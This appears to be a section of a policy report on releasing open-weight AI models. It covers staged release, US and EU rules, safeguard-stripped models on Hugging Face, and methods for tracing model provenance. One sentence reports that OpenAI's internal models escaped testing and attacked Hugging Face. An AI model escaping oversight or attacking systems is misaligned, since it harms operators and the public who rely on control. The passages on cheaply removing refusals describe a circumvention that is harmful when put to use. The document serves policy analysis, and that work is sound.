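Another of its rules could weaken the thresholds. Concordia AI and Z.ai base the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models, and recommend only light measures for a model well below them. If closed models improve quickly, a model could qualify for light measures even though it is more dangerous than one that needed full testing a year earlier. They do advise developers to review the cumulative effect of successive releases, which would catch the problem if developers carried out the reviews.

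### Releasing in stages

Developers can widen access to a model gradually. They might start with a few vetted testers, then let the public query the model on company servers, then offer fine-tuning there, and publish the weights last. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats that last step as the critical boundary, because the developer can no longer intervene once the weights are public.

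A developer can offer a fine-tuning service as a rehearsal for releasing a model's weights, which is a different purpose from the one it serves for a permanently closed model. Casper and colleagues point out that the developer would usually not want to screen customers' training data during the rehearsal, because it wants to see what misuse to expect after the release. But the rehearsal may miss some of that misuse, because someone who is planning a serious crime and knows the weights are coming has good reason to wait for them.

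Z.ai released GLM-5.3 this way in August 2026, giving access first to its security partners, then to users of its own servers, and then publishing the weights, all within about a month. Thinking Machines published Inkling's weights on the first day but held back those of a smaller version, Inkling-Small, until it had tested them, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). It released the smaller model's weights 15 days later, judging by the release date in Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026).

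A few weeks may be enough time to find a serious fault in a model but too little for hospitals or power companies to strengthen their defences. Thinking Machines acknowledges that defenders need capable models to prepare with, but that wider access always includes people who may misuse them. Its rule is to choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each step, which, if followed strictly, would sometimes mean keeping the weights private.

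### What the American government has said

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency that advises the president, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report President Biden had requested in an executive order on AI. The order defined a dual-use foundation model as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of weights that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, so the Biden administration already assumed that people could remove them.

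NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. It advised the government not to restrict the models then available, but to collect and evaluate evidence on their risks and prepare to act if those risks grew. Its advice was not binding. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is friendlier to open models. It says the decision whether to release a model openly is "fundamentally up to the developer", but that the government should create a supportive environment for open models. It says these models have geostrategic value because they could become global standards in business and research. The plan also tells CAISI to evaluate leading AI systems, including foreign ones, for national security risks. As a policy statement, it does not require developers to test a model before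 releasing it.

By late 2026, American politicians worried more about American companies using Chinese models than about those companies publishing weights. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). On November 20, two Republican committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, released the results of a joint investigation begun in April, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

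A report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE telecommunications equipment, which Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace. It warns that a model is harder to remove than the equipment, because people can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. It also says that anyone can strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3 with a few thousand dollars of computing.

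According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the chairs' twelve recommendations include an American open-weight initiative, a standard for where models come from, an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product, systematic testing of Chinese models, and a ban on using them in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. These are proposals to Congress and the administration and have no legal force.

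Most of the proposals address dependence on China and would do little about malicious fine-tuning. In the report's own example, someone broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, reportedly with an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. American purchasing rules, which apply to bidders for federal contracts, would not have stopped this. The proposals to share information about threats and strengthen defences might help against similar attacks.

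### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they are based. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. A company that doesn't sign it has to show compliance another way.

The duties took effect on August 2, 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

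Open models are exempt from some of the paperwork, but not if they pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of training compute is

operations ≈ 6 × (weights used per token) × (training tokens).

A model that uses 40 billion weights for each token would therefore reach the threshold after training on about 42 trillion tokens. The threshold is only a rough proxy for danger, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computing power.

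According to a summary by Concordia AI and Z.ai, providers of models above the threshold have to evaluate them, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Code does not ban publishing weights, but it calls for safety measures robust enough to withstand adversarial pressure, including fine-tuning attacks. No defence trained into a capable open model has met that standard, so a developer who wants to publish weights would do better to show that the model isn't dangerous enough to need such a defence.

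The law deals less well with people who alter a model afterwards. They take on a provider's duties only if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines offer an indicative test, which is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the test would miss almost every case of malicious fine-tuning, although a regulator could still argue that the change significantly affects the model's systemic risk.

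### Controlling copies after release

Once the weights are public, the sites that host them have more control than the developer. Stokel-Walker found that in July 2026 Hugging Face, the largest such platform, hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having their safeguards removed. The labels describe what a model will refuse rather than what it can do, so the count doesn't measure how dangerous the models are.

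Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. The policy depends on what a model is designed for, but a model without refusals may have no particular purpose. In early October the platform took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for offensive hacking. Another version by the same person, which supposedly refuses only 7.5 percent of harmful requests, remained available to users who accept certain conditions. Other people's models that were openly advertised for cyberattacks also stayed up. Hugging Face did not tell Stokel-Walker why it had removed only the one version.

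Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that removing them merely turns a model into "an answering machine". He says most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert, accepts that security professionals can use such models to investigate flaws, but thinks offering them to everyone creates obvious risks. Catherine Flick, who studies the ethics of technology, doubts that the benefits justify those risks, according to the Taiwanese report by 何 (2026), *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*.

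Hosting matters because one person can remove a model's safeguards and share the result with everyone else. If removing them costs $3,000 and 1,000 people download the modified model, that is $3 per user. If a tamper-resistant defence raised the cost to $300,000, it would still be only $300 per user, provided somebody was willing to pay the full amount and share the result. Concordia AI and Z.ai make the same point about skill, since once an expert team has removed the safeguards, ordinary users can run the model without knowing how to remove them.

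Platforms would find altered models more easily if they could tell where each one came from. Casper and colleagues describe three ways to do this. A watermark is an identifying signal that the developer builds into the model's weights or behaviour. Heritage inference compares the weights of two models to see whether one was derived from the other. Proof of training uses cryptography to show how a developer trained a model, for instance that the developer left out certain data.

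Watermarks can disappear when someone compresses, fine-tunes or merges models, all of which people do for ordinary reasons. Proof of training would take far too much computing for a large model. Heritage inference looks the most practical for a single suspicious model, because checking whether two models are independent is cheap. Checking a whole platform is harder. Comparing each of 6,500 models with every other takes

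6,500 × 6,499 / 2 ≈ 21 million comparisons.

If one in every 10,000 comparisons gave a false match, the platform would get about 2,100 false matches. Comparing each model with only 100 well-known originals would take 650,000 comparisons and produce about 65 false matches. That shortcut would still work poorly for models that combine several parents, copies made by distillation, and models whose origin someone has deliberately disguised.

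All these methods need something to examine, such as a file or a model that answers queries. A platform can use them to detect that an upload descends from GLM-5.3, and investigators can use them after a crime if they seize a computer. The methods can't show who downloaded a model or what someone is doing with it in private.

### The case for publishing weights

Supporters of open release don't generally argue that misuse is harmless. Thinking Machines, which sells a fine-tuning service and so benefits from open models, says that publishing weights indiscriminately isn't safe. But it argues that knowledge of what AI should do "lives with the people doing the work", so those people should be able to shape their own models. Every model carries the assumptions of whoever trained it, and open weights let others inspect and revise those assumptions. The company warns that without strong open models,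 expertise may become concentrated in a few laboratories, leaving everyone else less able to understand or govern the technology.

Concordia AI and Z.ai emphasise who gains access when weights are released. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to another company. Speakers of languages that large developers neglect can adapt a model to their needs, and researchers in poorer countries can build on work they couldn't afford to repeat. Security teams can inspect a model, adapt it and run it on their own machines during an attack, instead of relying on a few suppliers. Outside auditors can test a developer's claims.

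Keeping weights private doesn't prevent every kind of harm. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 after escaping internal testing. The same newsletter covers an open letter from that summer on the importance of open-weight models.

Many of these benefits don't require the most capable model. A hospital that summarises records has little use for a model that can build exploits, and if filtering worked well enough, a developer could publish a model without that skill. Researchers studying the most dangerous abilities, and defenders facing attackers with those abilities, need models at or near the frontier, though vetted access could serve some of these users. Casper and colleagues expect a good outcome to involve both open and closed models. They think some models may be too risky to publish,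 while others would concentrate too much power if kept closed.

### Why one country's rules may not bind another's developers

The United States can order an American company to withhold a model, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026, but it has no such power over a company in Beijing. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to it. Z.ai still published GLM-5.3, and Americans still downloaded it. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, as of October, the government had neither imposed a general ban on such models nor added more developers to the Entity List over distillation. A ban would restrict law-abiding companies far more than criminals.

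A ban on publishing weights in one country can still leave a large chance that developers elsewhere publish theirs. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers could each build a model with some dangerous ability, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of publishing its weights this year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. If one country bars its two developers from publishing, the chance falls to 1 − 0.8³, or 49 percent. Real developers also react to one another, so the remaining three might publish sooner to win the customers that the others have given up.

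A restriction on open releases delays the spread of new abilities most when it applies to the leading developers. The most capable open-weight models of 2026 have been Chinese, so an American ban would cause little delay, while a Chinese ban could cause a good deal. Ahead of planned talks on AI safety between Trump and Xi Jinping, Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, describes the spread of these models as a test of safeguards that depend on the developer's control. China may restrict its models for its own reasons. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the most advanced ones, which could slow the spread of new abilities abroad.
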